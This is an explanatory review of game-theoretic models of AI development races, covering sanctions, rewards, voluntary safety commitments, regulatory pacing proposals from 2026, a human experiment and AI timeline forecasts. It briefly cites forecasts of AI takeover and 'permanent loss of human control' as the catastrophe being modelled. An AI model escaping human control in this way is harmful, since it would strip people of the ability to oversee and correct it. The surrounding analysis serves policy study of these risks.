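When s_α is zero, this is the original boundary of the compliance zone. As s_α rises to s, the boundary falls to 1 − 1/s, above which two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones. A sanction that stops both developers therefore makes safety spread across the whole dilemma zone. An unsafe developer then earns nothing against a sanctioning rival, so whether safety spreads depends only on that comparison between two safe developers and two unsafe ones.

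This is a wasteful way to enforce safety, since the careful developer has to halt its own work. Punishment helps here even when the punisher loses as much as the punished developer, whereas in most cooperation games it helps only if the punisher loses much less.

The second row depends on measuring payoffs per round. The slowed rival still wins the whole prize, but it takes three times as long. If developers cared only about the size of the prize and not how soon they got it, slowing a rival that still wins would hardly deter it.

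Sanctioning also suffers from free-riding. When all developers are safe, those that never sanction do just as well as those that would, so non-sanctioning can spread by chance. Once enough developers have stopped sanctioning, unsafe ones can take over again. The simulated population cycles from unsafe to sanctioning to safe but non-sanctioning and back, so even an effective sanction doesn't eliminate unsafe development.

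### When a sanction goes too far

In the last row of the table, the careful developer sanctions its rival, giving up 0.3 steps a round to slow the rival by a full step, and wins the race. The expected payoffs at a 10 percent risk of a setback, which lies in the innovation zone, are as follows.

| Expected payoff per round | against a sanctioning developer | against an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
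| Sanctioning | 51.0 | 71.5 |
| Unsafe | 1.7 | 69.3 |

A developer earns more by sanctioning against either kind of rival, so sanctioning spreads. But two sanctioning developers earn 51 each, while two unsafe ones would earn 69.3 each. The paper calls this over-regulation, meaning that developers become safe at a level of risk where they would earn more by being unsafe.

Over-regulation arises when sanctioning lets the careful developer win. With an unsafe speed of 1.5, this requires the careful developer to lose less than one step a round and the rival to lose at least half a step more than the careful developer. The strength of the sanction isn't the cause, since a very strong sanction that stops both developers doesn't affect the innovation zone. The paper's simulations show the same pattern.

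This matters less when one developer's disaster ruins the others, because the innovation zone is then smaller.

### Rewarding a careful rival

In the same paper, a rewarding developer is always safe and speeds up a safe rival by s_β steps per round, at a cost of s_α steps to itself. It might share knowledge or lend staff. Rewarding developers spread at the expense of unsafe ones when

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

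If each developer gives up 0.3 steps to speed the other up by 1, the boundary falls from 0.78 to 0.62. A sanction with the same numbers works at any level of risk. The simulations favour rewards in the dilemma zone only when a developer gives up a lot to speed its rival up by much more, for instance 1.5 steps to speed it up by 3.

Rewards don't over-regulate because they don't last. In this example, a safe developer that accepts help and gives none wins the race and earns 201 per round, while its helper earns 1. Safe developers that don't help therefore soon replace helpers, and in the innovation zone unsafe developers then replace those safe developers.

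They also change what the best outcome is. Two developers that help each other would each move 1.7 steps a round and earn 86, more than the 77 that two unsafe developers would earn even with no risk of a setback. At these values, safe development with mutual help is best for the pair even in the innovation zone, but imitation never leads developers to it. They would need a way to ensure that help is returned.

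The paper recommends rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medicines.

### Agreements that developers may refuse

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) try to avoid over-regulation by punishing only broken promises. Their model has five kinds of developer. Before two developers race, each can offer to commit to safety, and the agreement takes effect only if both do.

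| Developer | Offers to commit | Conduct under an agreement | Conduct without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe joiner | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| Punishing joiner | Yes | Safe, and sanctions a cheat | Unsafe |
| False joiner | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Safe outsider | No | None possible | Safe |
| Open risk-taker | No | None possible | Unsafe |

Only a false joiner can be punished, because an open risk-taker never promised anything. The false joiner's partner may slow it down, though this also slows the partner, or an outside institution such as the European Union may do so.

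A developer gains little from refusing to join, however, because joiners drop their precautions when there is no agreement. In the short race, two honest joiners earn 51 each. If either refused, both would be unsafe and earn 77 × (1 − p_r), so joining is better when the risk is above about 0.34, which is also when safety is better for the pair. At lower risks, refusing is better, but the developers would also rather be unsafe, so there is no over-regulation.

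The simulations support this. Open risk-takers are the most common type in the innovation zone, and punishing joiners are the most common in the lower-risk part of the dilemma zone. At higher risks, safe outsiders become the most common because most developers then stay safe without an agreement.

Punishment still has to deter players who promise to be safe and then cheat. If an institution slows a cheat by half a step after its first unsafe round, the cheat then moves at the same speed as its partner, but it keeps its half-step lead from the first round and wins the prize. At a 60 percent risk, the cheat can expect about 41 per round, less than the 51 it would earn by keeping its promise. At a 40 percent risk, it can expect about 61.5, so cheating is more profitable. Han and colleagues likewise find that weaker institutional sanctions improve safety less in the dilemma zone.

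They expect their results to extend to larger groups. That seems right if the agreement takes effect only when everyone signs, because each developer then compares a race in which all are safe with one in which all are unsafe. With five developers, joining would benefit each developer when the risk is above 0.33, whereas safe development without an agreement spreads only when the risk is above 0.94. But if one developer refused to sign, all five would return to unsafe development.

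Leaving refusers alone makes sense if the developers bear all the losses themselves. At a 30 percent risk, both developers in the example would refuse, and this is the right outcome in the model even if the public would bear most of the damage from a disaster. Voluntary agreements can help developers do what is best for them as a group, but can't protect anyone whose losses the developers ignore.

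### The same rules in a long race

The payoff rules give quite different results in a long race, where the prize is negligible. The market is again worth 4 per round, safety costs 1, and customers never catch unsafe conduct. Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones when the risk is above 0.50.

| Steps lost per round (sanctioner, rival) | Sanctioning spreads above, short race | Sanctioning spreads above, long race |
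|---|---|---|
| No sanction | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 and 1 | Any risk | 0.36 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.60 | Never |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.33 | Never |

In a long race, developers live on their sales, so one that halts its own work to slow a rival gives up its income. If the rival can still move, it takes the whole market. The cheap sanction shifts sales towards the careful developer and goes slightly too far, since it spreads safety at risks between 0.36 and 0.50 as well. (The figure of 0.36 assumes that every unsafe developer risks a setback. The original formulas exempt one that loses the race, which would put the boundary at 0.67, so the sanction would be no help.)

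Rewards don't change behaviour in a long race because they speed up both developers equally, which leaves their shares of a fixed market unchanged. Losing customers does change behaviour, as the earlier results on monitoring showed.

A voluntary agreement could work in races of either length. In the long race, two joiners earn 1 each and two developers without an agreement earn 2 × (1 − p_r) each, so, as in the short race, developers gain from joining exactly when safety is better for the pair. Only the punishment for cheating has to differ. A developer that cheats should lose its speed or the prize in a short race, and its sales in a long one.

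### A cap on danger and a cap on delay

All of these results treat safety as something a developer does or skips in each round. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats it as knowledge that builds up over time, and examines whether a regulator can guarantee both that the danger in any month stays below a ceiling and that development falls behind by no more than a set amount. The delay matters because a foreign rival might take the lead. The model itself has no race, only a single lab that obeys the rule and divides its growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research.

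Most of the numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that set out several ways of slowing development in *How to pace the US frontier*. The scenario begins with AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. As in Gan's racing model, the transition takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, defined here as permanent loss of human control. The regulator can delay each milestone by up to 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader stood still. The ceiling is a combined hazard of 0.049 per month for three companies, or about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each month.

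If the lab had no safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 per month, enough to make catastrophe about 94 percent likely within a month. That hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all the lab's computing power goes to safety research, for a total of 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months (18 plus 12).

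Both promises therefore look possible if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes. At half that productivity, the same halvings would take more than 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises. Keeping both requires at least 17.2/30, or 57 percent, of the assumed productivity. Rescheduling the work can't lower this minimum, because the calculation is for a lab that already spends every month only on safety.

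A real policy also has to leave some computing power for building the AI. In Gan's solution, the lab spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follows the original 18-month path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it needs only an eighth of it for the path, instead of half, and can put the rest into safety. This works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level, and at that level the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers get no service for the whole 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

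The policy depends on early safety research remaining useful for much stronger models. If half of that knowledge became obsolete, even the assumed productivity would not be enough.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan derives his productivity level from the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict safety requirements would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, which he interprets as the effect of a 12-month pause. The 57 percent is a fraction of that guessed level, so the calculation is less useful as an estimate than for showing what a regulator would need to find out before making both promises.

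It also shows one way a shorter race is harder to make safe. If development at full speed took nine months instead of 18 and nothing else changed, the minimum productivity would rise from 57 to 82 percent of the assumed level. If development took 36 months, the minimum would fall to 36 percent.

### Why a late pause doesn't help much

At full speed, the hazard passes the regulator's promised ceiling after about 13 months. A pause that begins in month 14 can lower the hazard from then on, but people will already have been exposed to levels above that ceiling for weeks.

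A late pause may add danger because the lab keeps operating its current model while it waits. With the usual amount of safety research, a one-month pause at the start lowers the total hazard from 1.386 to 1.269. The benefit shrinks as models get stronger, and after month 15.9 a pause makes catastrophe more likely. By then the current model is dangerous, and little development remains that new safety knowledge could protect.

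A 12-month pause at the very start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. The monthly hazard still exceeds the ceiling later, so a policy can achieve a low overall risk without keeping the risk low in every month.

Delaying the pause can be better than pausing first if stronger models make safety research much more productive and early knowledge fades. When Gan assumes that productivity triples and half the knowledge is lost, the best time to pause is after about nine months. This lowers the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 30 percent if the pause comes first to 27 percent.

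### The proposals of November 2026

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants something close to Gan's two promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says the right choices can make the risks "very small". He rejects a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators who work inside AI companies with roughly an employee's access. The law would also control the pace of AI development, including by limiting how fast AI can improve itself.

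Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes a proposal that would let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. A company that trained a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait.

In a short race, exposure is a weak deterrent, so testing and evaluators would do little by themselves, but they would make other rules enforceable. A voluntary agreement needs someone to identify firms that join but don't comply, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model restraint is easier to sustain when firms can't hide their progress for long. In a long race, published test results could themselves deter unsafe work by driving customers away.

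The power to block is a sanction that can stop a careless developer without harming careful ones. In the race model, it would make safety prevail throughout the dilemma zone and the innovation zone. Amodei's version is less likely to over-regulate because it depends on the risk, not just on whether a developer skipped some precaution. But it works as intended only if officials can estimate that risk, and Lifland expects disputed judgments to be unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. Gan's results on late pauses also suggest that the power should cover training and internal use, as Amodei proposes, because a block on release alone may come after the company has been running a dangerous model for months.

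The waiting period is the most novel part and probably the weakest, because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate for artificial superintelligence (ASI) on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. In Gan's scenario, a company would use up the full year of permitted delay only if it did its research with models 21 months old.

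In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gan's formula gives a rough idea of how much difference this would make, treating the delay as a pause at the start of the 18 months with the usual amount of safety research.

| Extra time | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 126 days | 62% |
| 1 year | 40% |
| 2 years | 18% |

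The scenario assumes the 40 percent reduction, and the other reductions follow from it. The figure for 126 days is also somewhat high, because a waiting period would cause much of its delay later, when time is worth less. Still, the delay from a 60-day wait is only about a third of the year Amodei mentioned as the lower end.

Anthropic has said it will itself wait 14 days, as an experiment. Gould and Bostock put the resulting delay at 37 days if the rule applied throughout. In Gan's racing model, a company that accepted such a delay alone would lower its chance of beating an equal rival from 50 to about 48 percent. That small loss makes the experiment easy to try, but the delay also adds little time. Häggström (2026), who thinks companies should stop, supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that six more generations of models will be enough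 to reach the critical level. The waits would then add up to 84 days.

Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. In Gan's terms, Lifland thinks safety research is too unproductive for both promises to hold. If he is right, even a domestic law that works well can't solve the problem, because only an agreement with China can lift the limit on delay.

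A waiting period would also need careful drafting. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a company should send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model, and use that version only for safety tests until the period ends. The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90. The company could keep training during the wait, since a ban on further training would encourage it to submit fewer versions for testing. None of the race models covers these details, because in them everyone can see in each round whether a developer was safe.

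### Is it regulatory capture?

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called on the same day for strict limits. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve itself, for instance by keeping out competitors. He had already attacked the alarm about AI in September. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which helped set off the debate, was "orchestrated".

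A company's request for a rule is weak evidence of whether the company wants to exclude competitors or whether the rule would help the public. A binding rule raises developers' own payoffs throughout the dilemma zone, so a completely selfish developer there would ask for one even if it had no interest in excluding competitors and even if the rule did nothing for the public.

The race models can't show whether the objection is right, because they leave out new entrants, prices and the fixed cost of compliance. They are even biased in favour of capture. If a rule drove three of five developers out of a short race, the remaining two would find safety easier to sustain, and with both safe each would earn about 51 per round instead of 20. In the models, this would improve both safety and developers' earnings, with no account of what customers lose when they have fewer companies to choose from.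 Han and colleagues mention the danger that heavy regulation could keep start-ups out and leave a few large companies in control, but their model doesn't include it.

The objection fits some of Amodei's measures better than others. Risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators cost small companies a larger share of their income than they cost big companies, unless the law exempts companies far from the frontier. The power to block models gives officials considerable discretion, and established companies may be better able to influence how they use it. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to limit arbitrary decisions. The waiting period, by contrast, applies to models much stronger than existing ones, so it mostly slows the leaders and gives others time to catch up.

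A purely voluntary agreement would be harder to use against competitors because it doesn't bind outsiders. For the same reason, it could collapse as soon as one serious competitor refused to sign.

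## How do people behave in an experimental AI race?

Whether any of these rules would work depends on how developers respond to incentives, and the answers so far have come only from models. Fernández Domingos and Han had volunteers play a small version of the race. They gave much less weight to the risk of a setback than theory predicts, and they seem to have given more weight to what their rival had just done.

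### The rules of the experiment

The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 of them finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The main analysis covers 338 players.

Each player ran a company in a race for technological supremacy and chose in every round between options labelled SAFE and UNSAFE. A safe choice moved the company one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps. Both players also earned a payoff each round, in units worth 2 pence.

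| Player's payoff in one round | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after round 5 and after each later round. This makes nine rounds on average, though the instructions mistakenly gave the average as ten. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units, or £2, and tied players split the prize.

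Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of losing everything they earned in the race. The risk was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, and the maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version. For example, at a maximum of 60 percent, a player who was unsafe in three rounds out of nine faced a 20 percent risk. Only players who won or tied could lose their earnings this way. The players could see each other's choices, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

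Under these rules, a tiny lead greatly increases a player's expected winnings. Two players who are always safe expect 59 units each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move in a nine-round race and the other never responds, she wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that move carries only a 10 percent chance of losing everything, so she can expect about 99 units.

### The predictions made in advance

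The data did not support either of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered before collecting it. They had predicted that players would act more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 55.8 percent of the time at the 60 percent maximum and 56.4 percent at the 90 percent maximum. Based on how much individual players varied, the margin of error for this difference is about 6 percentage points either way, and somewhat more after allowing for partners' influence on each other. The experiment could therefore have missed a small effect, but it probably would have detected a large one.

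Before the race, the researchers measured attitudes to risk by having each player pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Pham and colleagues reanalysed the data and found almost no correlation between this choice and unsafe play (r = −0.015). For each of the six gambles, the players who picked it had an average unsafe rate between 49 and 62 percent.

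There is some evidence that people are less careful when the risk is very low, but it is weak. Players were unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent version, about 8 percentage points more than in the other two. (A figure caption in the paper reverses the direction.) The difference is barely significant in a test that treats players as independent, and it is not significant in regressions that account for the pairing. The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. The versions also ran at different times and drew different people. South Africans made up 69 percent of players in the 10 percent version, 23 percent in the 60 percent version and 43 percent in the 90 percent version.

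### Reacting to the rival

The findings behind the paper's title come from analyses the researchers chose after their registered predictions failed, so these findings are best read as hypotheses to test in the next experiment.

The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after a rival had made one. Among players who had been safe in the previous round, a rival's unsafe choice in that round nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply (coefficient 0.607 in the fullest regression). For a player who would otherwise have been equally likely to choose either option, this raises the chance of an unsafe choice from 50 to about 65 percent.

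The estimated strength of this reaction depends on the statistical method. The type of regression the researchers had preregistered gives each pair its own baseline. With that method, the coefficient falls to 0.28, which raises the odds by only a third and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Part of the larger estimate may therefore come from some pairs being riskier than others throughout. Those differences could be due to players influencing each other over several rounds, or to chance. The pattern at least fits the climate game, where players responded more to each other when they didn't know which round would be the last.

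*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has weaker evidence on falling behind than its title suggests. The effect of a player's position depended on what both players had just done. The odds below are calculated from the coefficients of the fullest regression.

| Choices in the previous round | Odds of an unsafe choice for each extra step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | 26% lower |
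| Only the rival unsafe | 8% lower |
| Only the player unsafe | 19% higher |
| Both unsafe | 23% higher |

Players who had just made a safe move were more likely to switch to an unsafe one if they were behind. Players who had just made an unsafe move were, if anything, more likely to make another if they were ahead. The result in the first row is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the regression leaves out the player's opening move. The effect of position is also hard to separate from a player's preference for unsafe moves, because players who prefer them will usually be ahead as a result of making them. Winners made unsafe moves 16 percentage points more often than losers.

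Pham and colleagues sorted the players by style of play. About half fell into a group that tended to open with an unsafe move and then respond to the rival, 39 percent into a group that opened cautiously, and only about 6 percent into a group that mainly tried to catch up. These shares are rough because the groups overlap a lot.

Opening moves also say something about later ones. Players who began with an unsafe choice had about 24 percent higher odds of being unsafe in later rounds, although this estimate, too, falls short of the usual standard of significance. None of these patterns predicts individual choices well. Pham and colleagues tried to predict each choice from the two previous moves, the gap between the players, the maximum risk and the round number. Their method put the most weight on the rival's last move, but it was right only 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give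 50. (The figure counts safe and unsafe choices equally.)

### A model with four strategies

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an imitation model of their game. The model includes the three strategies from the original race model (always safe, always unsafe and conditionally safe) and a fourth that starts unsafe and then copies the rival. They added the fourth because many people had opened with an unsafe move and then reacted to the other player.

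When players reliably copy whoever earns more, the winning strategy is always playing unsafe at a maximum risk of 10 percent, starting unsafe at 60 percent, and conditional safety at 90 percent. Unconditional safety never does well, because a player who starts unsafe beats it with one risky move.

When the risk is 90 percent, conditional safety does best because coming second is better than winning the race. When a conditionally safe player meets one who is always unsafe, she plays safe once, stays half a step behind for the rest of the race, and loses. Losers face no risk, so she keeps her round earnings, which average 16.6 units. The winner has a 90 percent chance of losing everything, which reduces the winner's expected earnings to 11.8 units.

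If losers faced the same risk as winners, as AI companies probably would, the conditionally safe player would expect only about 3 units in a nine-round race against an always-unsafe rival. She would expect almost 7 if she were always unsafe too.

The model comes close to the observed behaviour only when the researchers make imitation very noisy. In their best-fitting version, a player who compares herself with someone earning 10 units more copies that person 52.5 percent of the time, and players also try random strategies fairly often. Any model of this kind will come close to the data with enough noise, because people who picked one of the four strategies at random would be unsafe half the time, which isn't far from the 56 to 64 percent that the researchers observed. The four strategies are therefore compatible with what people did, but the fit is little evidence that people arrived at their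 behaviour in the way the model describes.

### How the theory did

For an unsafe speed of 1.5, the three risk levels fall in three different zones under the short-race boundaries of Han and colleagues. The experiment's payoffs differ somewhat from those of their model. In the model, unsafe developers finish sooner, so two of them collect the prize in less time, whereas in the experiment speed helps a player beat her rival but never ends the race early. The experiment's prize is also smaller, at about 11 units per round compared with 100 in the model's main short-race example, although the market benefit is 4 in both. Nobody in the experiment detects unsafe conduct.

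If we apply the same two tests to the experiment's own payoffs, for players who are always safe or always unsafe, the boundaries move from 0.33 and 0.78 to about 0.13 and 0.66, but the three risk levels still fall in three different zones. The predictions in the next table come from the four-strategy model with reliable imitation. The table's last column is a rough calculation from the average unsafe rates. For comparison, two players who were always safe would have expected 59 units each.

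| Maximum risk | Zone | Unsafe choices predicted | Unsafe choices observed | Rough expected earnings per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Innovation | 99.2% | 64.0% | 61 |
| 60% | Dilemma | 98.0% | 55.8% | 42 |
| 90% | Compliance | 1.9% | 56.4% | 31 |

The theory predicts a sharp change in behavior between 60 and 90 percent, and the players showed no sign of one. The exact threshold shouldn't count for much, because the 60 percent version lies very near it and slightly different assumptions could move it. But wherever the threshold is, the model with reliable imitation doesn't predict that people will be unsafe a little more than half the time on both sides of it, as the players were.

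This matters for policy mainly in the compliance zone, where Han and colleagues consider a safety rule unnecessary. The volunteers were not careful there, and by this estimate a rule would have nearly doubled their earnings. At 60 percent, a rule would have raised earnings by about 40 percent, and at 10 percent it would have made almost no difference.

One defense of the theory is that it describes the behavior people settle into after repeatedly imitating one another. The volunteers each played only one race, so they had no chance to learn that unsafe play at a 90 percent risk usually ends badly. Experienced players might behave more like the model, although real developers may not get many practice races either.

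The four strategies also leave out some tempting moves. Suppose two conditionally safe players have reached round 5 at a maximum risk of 90 percent, and one of them makes a single unsafe move before going back to being safe. There is a 20 percent chance that the race ends at once and she wins. Otherwise her rival copies the move and catches up, and both carry a small risk. The rules of the game imply that she gains about 2 units on average, and about 5 if the maximum risk is 60 percent. So complete safety isn't stable even at 90 percent once players can choose when to be unsafe. This makes the similar behaviour at the two risk levels less surprising, although it doesn't explain why so many people were unsafe in the first round.

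Language models are not a good substitute for the volunteers. Pham and colleagues had seven models play the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rates of unsafe play ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. Claude Opus 5 came closest to switching sharply between unsafe and safe play, choosing the unsafe option in nearly every decision at low risk and almost none at high risk. Most models stuck to a few of the patterns of play that the researchers identified, while people used all of them. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, as about half of its play fitted none of the patterns. Describing a model's company executive as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, so the results depend heavily on the wording of the task.

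### What would test the prediction about time

Every version of the experiment had the same length and prize, so it did not directly test whether a shorter race makes people less careful. Each race also had only two players, a player's setback hurt nobody else, and the stakes were a few pounds. The experiment does not show that competition caused the unsafe play, because every participant had a rival. Unsafe choices paid more in each round, so someone playing alone might have made them too.

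The project behind this experiment, Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, also includes plans to test sanctions, rewards and safety agreements with paid participants. Testing the prediction about time would need a different design, because a longer race both spreads the prize over more rounds and gives players more chances to respond to each other.

An experiment could separate these two effects by varying the prize and the number of rounds independently. The existing game would also need a risk of detection, because without one the model predicts no excess caution among players who are always safe or always unsafe. Suppose customers catch unsafe conduct in 60 percent of rounds and the maximum risk of a setback is 10 percent. With the market rule of Han and colleagues and an average of nine rounds, players could expect the following.

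| Expected earnings | Prize of 100 | Prize of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59.0 | 9.5 |
| Both unsafe | 55.4 | 10.8 |
| Safe, against an unsafe rival | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Unsafe, against a safe rival | 97.8 | 8.7 |

When the prize is large, a player earns more by always being unsafe than by always being safe, whatever her rival does, even though both players would be better off if both were safe. With the small prize, she earns more by being safe, but both would be better off if both were unsafe. The race model therefore predicts that people will be too careless when the prize is large and too careful when it is small, even though the risk is the same.

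Two further versions would last 36 rounds on average, with prizes of 400 and 4. The length and prizes would both be four times as large, so the incentives per round would stay the same and any change in behaviour would have to come from the longer interaction. The experimenters would need to adjust the exchange rate so that all four groups played for similar amounts of money. If players varied as much as in the existing experiment, 40 to 80 pairs in each version should be enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points.

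Each person should also play several races against new opponents, since the theory is about people who learn. Some could race against a computer whose moves the experimenters had fixed in advance. Its moves couldn't be a response to the player's, so this would show whether a rival's unsafe move causes an unsafe reply. In another version, one player's setback would wipe out both players' earnings. This would test whether shared danger makes people more careful, since the models' predictions differ on that question.

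## Does AI development today look like a short race or a long one?

In the race model, a race is short when the prize for winning outweighs what developers earn from customers on the way, however many years the race lasts. Placing today's AI industry in the model requires knowing how soon somebody might win, what winning is worth, how much time safety work takes, how often unsafe work is discovered, and who bears the losses when it goes wrong. Nobody has measured any of these directly, but events in 2026 offer rough proxies for most of them.

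### How soon could somebody win?

Han and colleagues do not specify what would count as supremacy. For frontier companies, a plausible finish line is AI that can do AI research without human help, since the company that owns it might then keep widening its lead over the others.

The nonprofit METR tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the task length at which models succeed half the time, measured mostly on software tasks, doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours. If the trend held, this length would reach a working month (about 160 hours) by late summer 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) by autumn 2028.

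Those tasks have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse when the work requires judgment. METR also asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as it was before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders can't check the assessment properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

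The study changed some forecasts by more than a year. In August, the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project gave a 50 percent chance that before 2029 a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected this to happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

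Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots and recently joined OpenAI's board, is similarly worried. He began a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He also told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down.

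Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that a simple extrapolation also gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but thinks it far from inevitable that progress would then keep accelerating. Research takes computing power for experiments as well as labour, and a shortage of computing power could still slow it down. Lifland, Cotra and Davidson all rely on the same partly secret study of one company, so their agreement on any point is weaker evidence than it seems.

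*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such forecasts with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that in September the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. Naam estimates that the figure for real work at OpenAI was about 12 minutes.

The gap looks smaller at lower reliability. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents finish 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore perhaps a tenth of METR's 27 hours, and at METR's rate of growth a tenfold gap is a delay of only one year. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly than the forecasts imply, although he measures this only from June to October.

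Larger panels expect a far longer race. Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May in which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 and expected it by 2050 if it comes. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of prediction, put it at 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every desk occupation, on at least 90 percent of tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

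The panel's short-term forecasts were too cautious. Its experts expected the task length at 80 percent reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

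This is a reason to lean towards expecting a race of a few years, but not a strong reason to rule out a long one. People who underestimate progress over 18 months may still be right that a later obstacle will take decades to overcome.

### What is winning worth?

A two-year race counts as short in the model only if the winner gains a lot. Anthropic's stock market listing gives a rough idea of the sums involved. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026), and its revenue over nine months was $33.2 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments*, 2026). Investors therefore value it at about 40 times its annualized revenue.

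The value of supremacy could be several times what investors pay for the shares, because the share price reflects only a chance of winning. But investors also pay for the profits they expect from ordinary products, and they might pay this much even if there were no prize for winning.

With the example values used earlier for long races, a race is short if the prize exceeds about 27 percent of what customers spend during the race. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year by July. The table shows how large the prize would have to be to make the race short, for different race lengths and growth rates.

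| Length of the race | Yearly sales, starting at $100 billion | Total sales | The race is short if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Constant | $0.1 trillion | $27 billion |
| 3 years | Double every year | $0.7 trillion | $190 billion |
| 5 years | Double every year | $3.1 trillion | $840 billion |
| 24 years (until 2050) | Grow 20 percent a year | $39 trillion | $10.6 trillion |

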